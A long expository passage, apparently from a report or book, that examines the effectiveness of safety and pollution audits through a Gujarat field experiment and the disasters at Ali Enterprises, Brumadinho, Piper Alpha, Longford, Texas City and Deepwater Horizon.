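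The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants improved. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases for plants at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over it. An honest report of a small violation was therefore unlikely to bring either penalty. More accurate audits may do little to change plants' behavior if nobody acts on the results.

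### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers tested random assignment, central payment at a higher fee and repeat readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They suspect that some parts would do little alone. A better-paid auditor who didn't fear a repeat reading could take the extra money without auditing more accurately, and central payment would not stop a plant from picking a lenient auditor if it could still choose.

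When the accuracy bonuses started a year later, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system but not at the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The experiment also compared two kinds of audit, rather than auditing with no auditing. It shows that more honest audits can reduce pollution, at least over two years and with a regulator willing to punish. The engineers could have become corrupt too if the system had lasted longer.

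The reform would be harder to apply to process audits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get a similar number, but two honest auditors may score a plant's safety management very differently, as they did in the studies of inter-rater reliability. A bonus for agreement would then mostly reward luck, and it could encourage auditors to give every plant an average score. Repeat checks would work better for the parts of a process audit that can be measured or tested, such as pipe thickness or whether an alarm works.

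### Who pays for factory audits

Western brands also use private auditors to check conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined which auditors report the most violations of the brands' codes of conduct. It covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, according to a 2021 summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid instead of the buyer, when the team had visited before, and when the team was all male, less experienced or less trained.

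The payment result is consistent with the one from Gujarat, but nobody assigned these auditors at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better factories, and a team on its second visit may find fewer violations because the supplier fixed those found on the first. Nobody repeated the audits either, to find out how many violations there really were.

### Ali Enterprises

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed nearly 300 workers. Three weeks earlier, on August 20, the Italian certification company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety, according to *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, the organization behind the standard.

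RINA says that the factory met the standard when auditors visited about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show substantially different conditions. A worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' advocacy group, that managers put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. If he is right, concealment explains at least part of the difference. A surprise visit might have exposed it, although hospital staff also change their behavior during unannounced surveys.

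Changing who paid might not have been enough. The German retailer KiK bought clothes from the factory. It says in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that it had an independent firm audit the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". A buyer has less reason than a supplier to want a false pass, but it may still want a supplier with low prices to pass.

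### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed about 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam, and a Brazilian subsidiary of the German testing company TÜV SÜD had declared it stable four months earlier.

The auditors' report was much less reassuring than the declaration. *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019) describes drainage pipes that cows had damaged, siphons installed upside down and signs of erosion inside the dam. Earlier audits had reported these problems, but nobody had fixed them. Many water-pressure readings from inside the dam were missing or inconsistent, and some put the water above the surface.

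The auditors nevertheless used these readings to calculate a factor of safety, which is the dam's strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor below 1 is expected to fail. They got 1.09 for a collapse by liquefaction, in which wet mine waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. They judged the dam stable because anything over 1.05 covered the error in their method. But that margin did not cover errors in the data, which the same report called unreliable. Emerman notes that Canadian guidelines recommend a factor of at least 1.5.

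Internal emails suggest that the auditors knew their analyses had fallen short of the official level for certification. *Brazil dam* reports that they got around this by changing how they certified the dam and attaching conditions on its use (Hill, 2019). At a civil trial in Munich this month, a lawyer for the roughly 1,500 claimants said that Brazilian staff had raised concerns with a German engineer, and that the decision to certify came immediately afterwards (Knauth, 2026, *Unfall*). TÜV SÜD denies liability and says its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in Brazil in February, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the victims.

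Vale may have deceived the auditors as well. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), accused it of manipulating dam audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. According to NYU School of Law's record of the case, the complaint also alleged that Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data and hid important information from its auditors. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over 'False and Misleading' Claims About Safety* (2022) reports that Vale denied the allegations. The case ended in 2023 with Vale paying $55.9 million.

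Even if Vale hid information, the auditors' report contained enough to justify refusing the declaration, so Brumadinho looks mainly like a wrongful approval, though it also involved findings that nobody fixed. An independent engineer who read the whole report could have challenged the result without visiting the dam. A repeat check like Gujarat's might have worked well here, whereas at Ali Enterprises a checker would have had to visit on the right day.

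### No experiment on major accidents

No experiment has tested whether audits prevent major accidents. The trials described here measured injuries and routine pollution, and few of the workplaces in OSHA's lottery could have had a disaster on the scale of Brumadinho.

Directly testing whether inspections reduce disasters is not feasible. If inspections reduced disasters by 9%, the larger estimate for serious injuries, a researcher would need about 3,500 disasters to detect the effect reliably, by the earlier formula. At about one disaster per 1,000 site-years, that would require 3.7 million site-years. OSHA's lottery provided about 53,000 over four years.

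An experiment on lesser chemical accidents is more realistic. At the rate in Rosenthal and colleagues' data, one reportable accident per facility every 40 years, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 28,000 facility-years. The 15,219 facilities in EPA's database at the time would have provided that in about two years. Detecting a 9% reduction would have taken about ten years. Both would take longer now if accidents have become rarer. Regulators could randomly vary who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, as Gujarat did, so they would not have to leave half of the facilities without audits.

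## Favourable audits before the Piper Alpha and Longford disasters

No experiment has tested whether audits predict disasters, so much of the argument rests on what investigators found after individual disasters. In the six months before the disasters at the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Longford gas plant, outsiders had checked how the operator managed safety and found little wrong. At BP's Texas City refinery, auditors had given plenty of warning. Studying only disasters introduces the bias described earlier, but the inquiries into Piper Alpha and Longford show in unusual detail what the auditors missed and how hard it would have been to find.

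### Two permits for one pump

Occidental Petroleum operated the Piper Alpha platform in the British part of the North Sea. On July 6, 1988, explosions and fires destroyed it and killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

The Piper Alpha disaster began with a failure of the permit-to-work system, which is supposed to stop one job from making another dangerous. A maintenance crew needs a written permit before it takes equipment apart, and operators must not restart the equipment until the crew has finished and returned the permit. The system works only if the operators know about every open permit.

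One of the platform's pumps for condensate, a mixture of light liquid hydrocarbons, had two open permits that day. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Lord Cullen's public inquiry report by an American process safety organization, gives this sequence:

1. Workers removed the pump's safety valve for testing and loosely fitted a metal blank in its place.
2. They had not finished by the end of the shift, so their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators.
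3. At the shift handover, staff discussed a separate repair to the pump but not the missing valve.
4. The other condensate pump stopped that night. The operators knew only about the repair permit, and had the first pump restarted.
5. Condensate leaked past the blank and ignited.

The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different rooms. Cullen had to reconstruct some of this because key witnesses had died and most of the equipment was still on the seabed, as Vielvoye (1990) reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

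Breaches of the permit procedure were routine. Permits often lacked signatures or the results of gas tests. The operators' representatives often signed off a job without looking at it, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk instead of handing them over in person. A platform worker named Rae told a National Academies workshop that he sometimes found nobody in the control room to sign a permit, so he waited. He also said that Occidental usually stopped production for three to six weeks in summer to test the safety valves, but in 1988 it tested them with the platform running.

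### Why managers thought the permits were fine

Occidental's lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems. Managers did not check the system independently. They took the lack of reported problems as good news and assumed that they "knew that things were going all right" (quoted in CCPS).

A lack of reported problems is good evidence that nothing is wrong only if people would report problems when they occurred. Workers who skip a signature every day may stop seeing the omission as a problem, and they have little reason to report themselves.

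Managers had received some bad news. In a 2018 speech, Cullen described how a rigger had died on the platform nine months before the disaster. The night shift had improvised a lifting job without the extra permit it needed, and the day shift had not passed on enough information. The same two weaknesses later let the pump start. The company's board of inquiry did not examine the quality of handovers, and the changes that followed had no lasting effect. Occidental pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death partly caused by a permit problem. A senior maintenance technician also complained about the permit system at a headquarters meeting in 1988.

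Wallace (1990) describes North Sea operators' self-audit programs, which included an annual 24-hour visit to each facility by senior managers, and says that some companies used the International Safety Rating System, the scheme behind the star ratings discussed earlier. According to SPE's *Process Safety*, Occidental also had regular safety audits, which Cullen criticized as ineffective.

At least one audit of Piper Alpha did find an important problem. In 1983, auditors of the platform's fire protection recommended that staff stop switching the fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. Staff kept doing it, and after the first explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Even if the pumps had started, the water might not have helped much, because tests in May 1988 had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the area where the fires were worst.

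Occidental's managers also had three reports from 1986 to 1988 on the effects of a large gas fire. According to the last one, the structure could fail within 10 to 15 minutes. The managers thought such a fire unlikely and rejected fireproofing and underwater shutoff valves as impractical. The gas pipelines ruptured within an hour and a half of the first explosion, destroying the platform.

### Two government inspections

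Inspectors from Britain's Department of Energy visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. They examined a sample of the equipment and practices to judge the safety of the whole platform. Cullen allowed for the limits of sampling but still called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had missed deficiencies that he considered clear-cut and easy to find.

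Cullen's criticism seems fair about the permits. If a fifth of them lacked a signature or a gas test result, an inspector who read 20 would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one incomplete permit. The other breaches would have been harder to catch, because a signed permit looks the same whether or not the person who signed it visited the job. The inspector would have had to stand in the control room at the end of a shift, and the staff might have behaved better with him there.

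Cullen blamed the poor inspections partly on too few inspectors and inadequate guidance. But he also doubted that this kind of inspection could show how well a company managed safety, even with more inspectors.

### The safety case

Cullen recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, a document that identifies an installation's major hazards and shows that its design and safety management system can control them. The operator would update the case regularly and audit its own system. The regulator would review some of those audits, carry out further audits itself where necessary, and inspect the installation to see whether the system was producing results. Cullen also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive. The government accepted all 106 recommendations, and the safety case regulations followed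 in 1992.

Under the new system, the regulator's auditors tried to trace a clear link between senior managers' decisions and what happened at the worksite (Blackmore, 1995). This addressed a weakness Cullen had seen in Occidental's top managers, who "said and believed all the right things" but did not check that people carried them out.

The evidence on whether safety cases worked is weak. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an early academic evaluation, calls the regulations a major step in the right direction but finds gaps in them. It also notes that a few disasters had driven up the North Sea's death rate, so a fall in deaths after 1988 would be hard to interpret. By the rule of three, even decades without another Piper Alpha would prove little, because disasters of that size were already rare. Almost immediately after the disaster, the government had also ordered operators to install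 or move emergency shutdown valves, which may explain part of any improvement in safety.

Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* cites claims that 11 important safety valves failed to work properly during a shutdown of the Piper Bravo platform. A government inspection had found serious maintenance shortfalls there, whereas inspections of Piper Alpha had not reported such problems. A consultant said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Cure for Audit Fatigue* that North Sea drilling contractors felt they were "being audited to death" because operators and regulators had no common standard.

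### The explosion at Longford

Esso Australia, a subsidiary of Exxon, ran three connected gas plants at Longford, Victoria. On September 25, 1998, a heat exchanger in Gas Plant 1 broke open. The explosion and fire killed two workers, injured eight and cut off most of the state's gas for about two weeks. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion.

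The plant used hot oil to heat some of its vessels. That morning the oil pumps stopped, while very cold liquid continued to flow through the heat exchanger. The exchanger's temperature fell from around 100°C to about −48°C, which made the steel brittle. About four hours later, operators restarted a pump, and the hot oil stressed the cold metal until it cracked.

None of the people dealing with the problem understood the danger in time. The trial judge described a maintenance fitter who saw the ice, said he was leaving and cycled away just before the explosion. According to the Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, the fitter had learned about the hazard in the navy, not from Esso.

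### A world-class system and a clean bill of health

Exxon developed its Operations Integrity Management System after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. The system had 11 parts, including risk assessment, training, incident investigation and regular audits of the system. Safety professionals widely considered it world-class, and another major oil company copied much of it.

In March and April 1998, an outside team examined how well Esso was applying the system. The team concluded that Esso had applied it successfully and that managers were highly involved. *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (Hopkins, 2003) describes this review as a major Exxon audit that gave Esso "a clean bill of health".

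The Royal Commission that investigated the accident found this hard to reconcile with its own evidence and concluded that the team's method was flawed. The operating manual in the Gas Plant 1 control room had no procedure for a loss of warm oil, no safe temperatures for the heat exchanger and no instructions for shutting down the plant. An older manual, which operators no longer used, included an instruction to shut down part of the plant if the oil stopped, but gave no reason for it.

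The system itself may have made such gaps harder to see. Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, counts about 140 manuals and other documents. The commission found them repetitive and often impenetrable, and thought that administering the system had become an activity in its own right, separate from running the plant.

### The missing hazard study

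Under its own procedures, Esso was supposed to carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of its existing plants. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant section by section with prompts such as "no flow", "low temperature" and "high level", asking what could cause each condition and what would happen next. A team considering "no flow" for the warm oil would have asked which vessels would get cold.

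Esso did these studies for Gas Plants 2 and 3 in 1994. Every year from 1995 to 1998 it budgeted for one at Gas Plant 1, the oldest of the three, but never did it. Exxon had told its subsidiaries to study plants more than 20 years old, and Gas Plant 1 had opened in 1969.

Other checks had gaps because people expected the HAZOP to fill them. A 1994 risk assessment of Gas Plant 1 mostly left out process upsets, since the HAZOP was due the next year. Another assessment was due in 1997, but Esso postponed it to 1999. In 1997, people studying a modification to the plant noticed that cold liquid could spill over into the oil stream, which is how the accident began, but they dismissed this as insignificant.

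The commission thought it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident. Exxon's investigators said only that such a study might have identified the low-temperature hazard, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999) reports. Their draft report called the lack of a HAZOP a contributing factor, but the final version did not mention it.

### Esso's account and Hopkins's

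Esso told the commission that operators' mistakes had caused the accident, and denied that any organizational failure had contributed. It particularly blamed Jim Ward, who was running the control panel that morning.

The operators did make mistakes. The night shift failed to tell the day shift about abnormal conditions in the plant, Ward did not respond properly to an alarm when the oil pumps stopped, and restarting the oil finally broke the heat exchanger. But so many alarms went off in normal operation that operators treated them as a nuisance, and Esso had no system for marking the critical ones. Ward also had no procedure to follow. Even Esso's operations manager said he had not known before the accident that losing the warm oil was dangerous. Esso's account describes part of what happened but doesn't explain why experienced people made these mistakes.

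The commission rejected Esso's attempts to blame its workers and found that the "real causes" were inadequate training and the lack of procedures. It also found that Esso had been wrong to rely on its management system. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan source, Esso pleaded not guilty at a criminal trial in 2001 but stopped blaming the operators. A jury convicted the company on 11 workplace safety charges, and the judge fined it A$2 million.

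Hopkins, who gave expert evidence to the commission, traces the accident further back, to how Esso measured safety. Esso counted injuries that kept workers off work, and had reduced these almost to zero. He argues that this measure led it to neglect process safety. Staff rarely reported process upsets that caused no injury or damage. On August 28, four weeks before the explosion, the plant lost its flow of warm oil and ice formed on the pipes, but nobody filed a report. An investigation would probably have taught operators what to do the next time.

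Hopkins blames the missing HAZOP on cost-cutting, whereas the commission found no satisfactory explanation for it. The commission also found that Esso's maintenance practices did not contribute to the accident. Hopkins disagrees, because a faulty valve had gone unrepaired for two weeks and the accident began when operators worked around it. He admits that judging what would have happened otherwise is speculative.

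Hopkins is especially critical of the 1998 audit, writing that "Any audit which conveys only good news is a bad audit." This goes a little far as a general rule, but a complicated plant nearly 30 years old should have given auditors something to criticize. Hopkins notes that they missed that the HAZOP had not been done and that staff were not reporting major process upsets, even though they had specifically examined incident reporting.

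Hopkins also thinks a safety case would almost certainly have forced Esso to do the HAZOP. Victoria required safety cases for its gas pipelines, but not for Longford. In 2000 the state extended the requirement to about 50 major hazard sites, which had to submit their cases by June 30, 2002. *Safety Case Implementation* (Cooke and Sheers, 2003) describes the process. Esso carried out a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 after the accident, but it might have done so without the new rules.

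### Would a better audit have found the faults?

The two disasters followed several different checks, which failed in different ways:

| Check | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha fire protection audit, 1983 | Auditors objected to leaving the fire pumps on manual, but the practice continued | Fault found but not fixed |
| Piper Alpha inspections, 1987 and 1988 | Inspectors missed easily discoverable deficiencies | Wrongful approval |
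| Longford risk assessment, 1994 | Assessors left process upsets to the planned HAZOP | Hazard outside the scope |
| The same assessment | Assessors noted that staff could not quickly isolate the plant's vessels in an emergency, but apparently nobody acted | Fault found but not fixed |
| Longford audit, 1998 | Auditors praised the system despite the missing HAZOP and procedures | Wrongful approval |

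Neither case seems to have involved concealment. Occidental's managers were misinformed about the permits, but mostly because they didn't look.

Because investigators have hindsight, the most convincing evidence is what people knew or had written down at the time. On Piper Alpha, this includes the technician's complaint, the guilty plea and the sprinkler tests, which Occidental completed a month before the last inspection. An inspector who asked for recent test results and accident reports would have had good reason to fail the platform. But a failed inspection might not have saved it, since its managers had already dismissed similar warnings.

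The evidence is stronger at Longford. An auditor could have asked for the date of each plant's last HAZOP and noticed that one was missing, without knowing anything about brittle steel. Finding the hazard would have been much harder, because few people at Esso knew enough to mention it. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) concludes that companies should measure whether operators can diagnose problems in a plant, not just whether they have had training. An auditor could have checked this by asking a few operators what they would do if the warm oil stopped flowing.

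The Victorian Coroner recommended that Esso's auditors make "hunting for errors" their purpose and treat each error found as an achievement. But Esso had already put off the HAZOP for three years, so it might also have ignored an auditor's finding. Even if it had agreed at once, it would have had only about five months to do the study, write new procedures and train the operators. It could have copied the old manual's instruction for a loss of warm oil into the current manual much sooner.

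## Audit warnings before Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Unlike the outside team at Longford, which praised a safety system with a serious gap, auditors and consultants at BP's Texas City refinery had warned managers for years that the plant was in a bad state. An explosion there on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured 180.

The accident happened as workers restarted a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, and the tower's emergency relief valves opened. The liquid poured into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects such discharges, and shot out of the drum's open stack. An idling vehicle probably ignited the vapor. All the dead were in or around contractors' trailers near the unit.

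### Warnings from 2002 to 2005

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the warnings mostly from documents that BP wrote before the explosion.

In 2002, a new director of BP's plants in the Texas City area thought the refinery was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years and was seriously concerned that a major accident could happen. BP executives in London saw the results, and the head of refining asked how the site had got into this state. A second study attributed the refinery's condition to a decade of cuts, including a 41% fall in maintenance spending between 1992 and 1999.

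The first team recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly for infrastructure such as tanks and docks. It also wanted a further study of what the process units needed, but nobody did one. In October, BP's head of refining warned that the business was in a financial "crisis mode". The manager of the part of the refinery where the explosion later happened then ordered cuts, including a stop to new training courses.

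In September 2003, BP audited its Texas City site against its company-wide policy on health, safety and the environment. The auditors wrote that "the current condition of the infrastructure and assets is poor". They also found that managers let safety actions go overdue without intervening. The site's leader was disappointed because many of the problems had come up before. Managers responded to the finding about the site's condition with measures in the 2005 budget, more than a year after the audit. The auditors had also told them to stop tolerating exceptions to safety standards, mainly by dealing with major risks and overdue inspections, but BP responded with a program focused on workers' behavior.

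In March 2004, BP's internal auditors in London summarized 35 such audits from across the company. They found problems with leadership and accountability at 28 of the 35 business units, and reported that units did not understand or address major hazards. The chief executive of refining and marketing told managers to review vehicle safety and whether workers were following BP's "Golden Rules", which mostly covered jobs such as lifting and working at heights. Texas City did its review in May and introduced a policy of punishing deliberate rule-breaking.

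Also in March 2004, a furnace pipe ruptured at Texas City and caused a $30 million fire. During maintenance, staff had found that the pipe was thinning but had not repaired it. When the chief executive of refining and marketing visited in July, managers reported a "best ever" injury rate and presented plans for more work on rule-following. They had no plan to improve process safety and a new goal of cutting maintenance spending. The injury rate does not count deaths, and a contractor had died in a fall in May. In September, hot water and steam fatally burned two more workers.

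Late that year, the refinery's leader hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to find out the "brutal facts" about safety. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Their January 2005 report described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers told the consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's managers accepted the findings and presented them to two BP vice presidents in February. On March 17, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader summarized the survey for supervisors and added that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

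BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City. They decided not to because the injury rate had improved.

### Bonuses for fewer injuries

The Texas City refinery's process safety manager well understood the difference between process safety and personal safety. In 2004, the manager co-wrote an article about accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. The article warned that days lost to injury are a poor guide to process safety.

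BP's bonuses gave people at the Texas City refinery a reason to concentrate on injuries. Cost measures made up half of the bonus and safety made up 10%, and the only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate. BP removed the completion of process safety actions from the formula in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager noted that the fall followed this change. Budget cuts may also have contributed.

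Employees reported 48,000 safety observations in 2004 under a program that focused on how people worked and rarely covered process safety. Meanwhile, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

The programs on rule-following were relevant to the explosion, since operators departed from the startup procedure and staff skipped a review that would have cleared nonessential people from the area. But three pieces of the tower's equipment were also faulty. Managers knew this before the startup, yet nobody had repaired them, and a campaign about workers' behavior would not have fixed that problem.

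Texas City was mainly a case of auditors finding a fault that nobody fixed, one of the four ways a disaster can follow an audit. But most of the warnings were about the refinery as a whole rather than the unit that exploded. BP's process safety auditors examined parts of that unit's safety management in 2001 and 2004, but none of their findings mentioned the unit by name. Even if BP had spent the full $235 million, most of it would have gone to other parts of the site.

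The unit's own records showed that the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups over the previous five years. Operators had not reported this, and managers had not checked the records for it. An auditor who checked the records of two startups at random would have had at least a 93% chance of finding an example.

### How BP audited its refineries

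After the explosion, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined all five of BP's US refineries. It judged them against best practice, so its criticisms don't necessarily mean that BP's audits broke the law.

BP audited process safety at each refinery every three years, and each audit usually took one week. The panel doubted that a team could review a whole refinery thoroughly in that time. The auditors mainly checked whether the refinery complied with the rules and had the required systems. They apparently did not check whether those systems made the refinery as safe as intended, or compare the refinery with the best in the industry.

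It is less clear how much the auditors saw for themselves. The Baker Panel reported that they spent 60% to 70% of their time checking compliance in the field, but the Chemical Safety Board and BP's own investigators concluded that audits at Texas City focused on management systems rather than practice. Both accounts could be right, because the auditors spent most of their time talking to staff rather than watching them work.

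Auditors needed ten years of experience, but none of it had to be in auditing, and BP gave them no formal training in how to audit. The panel's consultants thought teams at three refineries had put some breaches of regulations or BP policy in the lower of two priority classes. At Whiting, Indiana, and Toledo, Ohio, the consultants also found problems they believed an earlier BP team had missed.

Nearly all the auditors were BP employees from other sites, so they knew little about how other companies managed the same hazards. Their reports went to the managers of the refinery they had audited, who were largely free to decide how to respond. The vice president whose department coordinated the audits did not receive the reports.

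Refineries also decided for themselves when they had dealt with a finding, and no outsider checked until the next audit. In 2002, auditors at Cherry Point, Washington, found that the refinery had not tested the fire water systems in two units. The refinery marked the finding closed. In 2005, auditors found that the refinery still had not done the tests, and wrote that it had closed the finding "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance".

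BP would make a concerted effort to clear its backlog of overdue equipment inspections but would not fix the cause, so the backlog grew again before the next audit. In mid-2005, BP's refining business had 2,378 open action items, almost a third of them late. BP's own reviewers criticized its slow follow-up three years in a row.

### Changes since Texas City

By 2007, BP was creating a separate audit group. It planned to hire about half of the auditors from outside the company, give audit teams ten days on site, and report overdue corrections to BP's chief executive. These were sensible answers to the panel's criticisms, but the panel could not yet tell whether they would work.

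In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a 2025 review, the Chemical Safety Board counts 25 of its 26 recommendations as successfully closed. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, now has standards that keep light wooden trailers out of hazardous areas and limit working hours. Another standard, from April 2010, defines four tiers of process safety indicators, with the top two suitable for public reporting and the others for use inside a plant. BP appointed directors to oversee process safety and began tracking measures such as fires, leaks and overdue inspections.

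The one open recommendation is for OSHA to require a safety review before organizational changes, such as mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts. The Board classes OSHA's response as unacceptable. This gap is important because BP's own studies often attributed the poor condition of the Texas City refinery to budget cuts. The closed recommendations show that companies and industry bodies acted on the Board's advice, but the review gives no accident rates to show whether refineries have become safer.

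### Overdue maintenance on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion and fire killed 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. BP was leasing the rig from its owner, Transocean.

BP's September 2009 audit of the rig found 390 overdue maintenance jobs, amounting to 3,545 hours of work, and described the backlog as excessive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010). Ten technicians working 12-hour shifts could have cleared it in about a month. Claims Journal (2010), citing the *Sunday Times*, reports that the jobs were more than a month late. Some involved the blowout preventer, the device on top of the well meant to seal it in an emergency.

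A BP lawyer brought up these figures at a hearing after the disaster, while questioning Transocean's chief engineer on the rig. But the audit was BP's own, and BP was still using the rig seven months after the audit.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* confirms that the Deepwater Horizon had every certificate it needed. The rig sailed under the flag of the Marshall Islands, which left all inspections to private organizations and sent no officials aboard to oversee them. The Coast Guard itself only checked certificates, tested safety devices and watched emergency drills. Its investigators concluded that the Marshall Islands had "effectively abdicated" its responsibilities and that the Coast Guard's oversight of foreign rigs was also too limited. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling,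 had inspected the rig on April 1 and found no violations.

Deepwater Horizon had also gone seven years without an injury that made a worker miss work, and BP and Transocean officials were visiting on the day of the explosion partly to congratulate the crew. As at Longford and Texas City, the injury record was a poor indicator of the danger of an explosion.

The crew was less confident. In the weeks before the blowout, workers said in a confidential survey commissioned by Transocean that they often saw unsafe behavior, and many feared reprisals for reporting mistakes. Some thought drilling took priority over planned maintenance, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Energy Voice describes an inspection just before the disaster that found faults in the controls for the rig's watertight doors.

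### Which findings concerned the well

BP's own investigation, summarized in Safety+Health's *BP releases Deepwater Horizon inspection report*, found that the cement in the well failed to hold back the oil and gas. A pressure test should have revealed this, but BP and Transocean staff wrongly accepted the result. According to the Miami Herald (2010), the report also says that Transocean's crew failed for 40 minutes to recognize and act on the flow into the well. The blowout preventer then failed to seal the well.

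The findings from before the disaster mostly concerned other things:

| Finding | Possible role in the disaster |
|---|---|
| Overdue maintenance on the blowout preventer, September 2009 | May have contributed to its failure to seal the well |
| Many alarm conditions on the driller's fire and gas panel, 2009 | May have weakened the warning once gas reached the rig |
| Corroded electrical equipment in areas where gas could collect, April 2010 | May have ignited the gas, but did not cause the blowout |
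| Faulty controls for watertight doors, shortly before the blowout | No role in the well failure |
| Workers' fear of reporting mistakes, early 2010 | May have discouraged people from speaking up |

The finding about the driller's panel comes from *Deepwater Horizon Part 3*, on the specialist website Ships and Oil, and is less certain than the rest. The finding about electrical equipment comes from the Coast Guard, whose investigators could not determine exactly what ignited the gas.

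The work on the blowout preventer is the only item directly connected to the well. Its importance depends on whether the overdue jobs involved the parts that failed, and whether the crew had done them by April. BP's investigators wrote that Transocean's records showed "instances of an ineffective maintenance management system". That fits the September audit, but BP had an interest in blaming Transocean because both companies could face heavy penalties.

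None of these findings dealt with the cement or the pressure test. The cement job was still seven months away in September 2009, so an auditor could not have examined it, but could have asked how BP and Transocean decided whether a well had passed its pressure test and who could stop work if the result was unclear. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill attributed the disaster to a series of mistakes and "an overall failure of management", which is the sort of problem a process audit is supposed to find. An audit of the rig's equipment and maintenance was unlikely to find it, because many of the important decisions concerned the well.

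### Warnings at sites that had no disaster

These warnings may stand out only in hindsight. This can be tested because the Baker Panel also examined four BP refineries that had no such disaster. The table compares findings from before the explosion with the number of "major incidents" BP recorded at each refinery. BP counted deaths and large financial losses as major incidents, but also some spills and problems with regulators.

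| Refinery | Equipment overdue for inspection or testing | Major incidents, 2000 to 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Relief valves, pressure vessels, tanks and piping; numbers not given (2004) | 10 |
| Whiting | 100 relief valves and 534 alarm components (2003) | 18 |
| Carson, California | 650 relief valves and 62 pressure vessels (2002) | 4 |
| Toledo | 54 safety valves and 77 personnel protection monitors (2004) | 4 |
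| Cherry Point | 89 safety valves, 81 vessels and 37 tanks (2002) | 0 |

Overdue inspections were a problem at every refinery, so BP could not have predicted from that finding alone which one would explode. The refineries can't be ranked by their number of overdue inspections either, because the larger ones have more equipment to inspect. Whiting had more major incidents than Texas City.

The March 2004 review has the same weakness. If Texas City was one of the 28 business units with leadership problems, 27 of the other 34 (79%) had them too.

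Whiting also had a fault that would have looked damning after an explosion. In 2006, the panel's consultants read two years of operators' logs for one of its towers and found that seven of the eight pressure-relief assemblies had shown abnormal pressure, which could have stopped the relief system from working. BP's investigation found that the problem had been going on for seven years.

However, these findings were not necessarily false alarms. As the earlier example of a good audit showed, most sites that deserve to fail an audit have no disaster in a given year. All five refineries may have been too dangerous, and Texas City may just have been unlucky. Toledo had a fatal fire in 2022, but that was too long after the audits to be much evidence of their accuracy.

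The most striking prediction was in Texas City's safety plan of March 15, 2005, which warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The site had suffered 23 deaths in 30 years. If deaths were independent and continued at that rate, the chance of at least one more would have been about 54% over 12 months and 68% over 18. There was therefore good reason to expect a death, but the plan did not predict an explosion that would kill 15.

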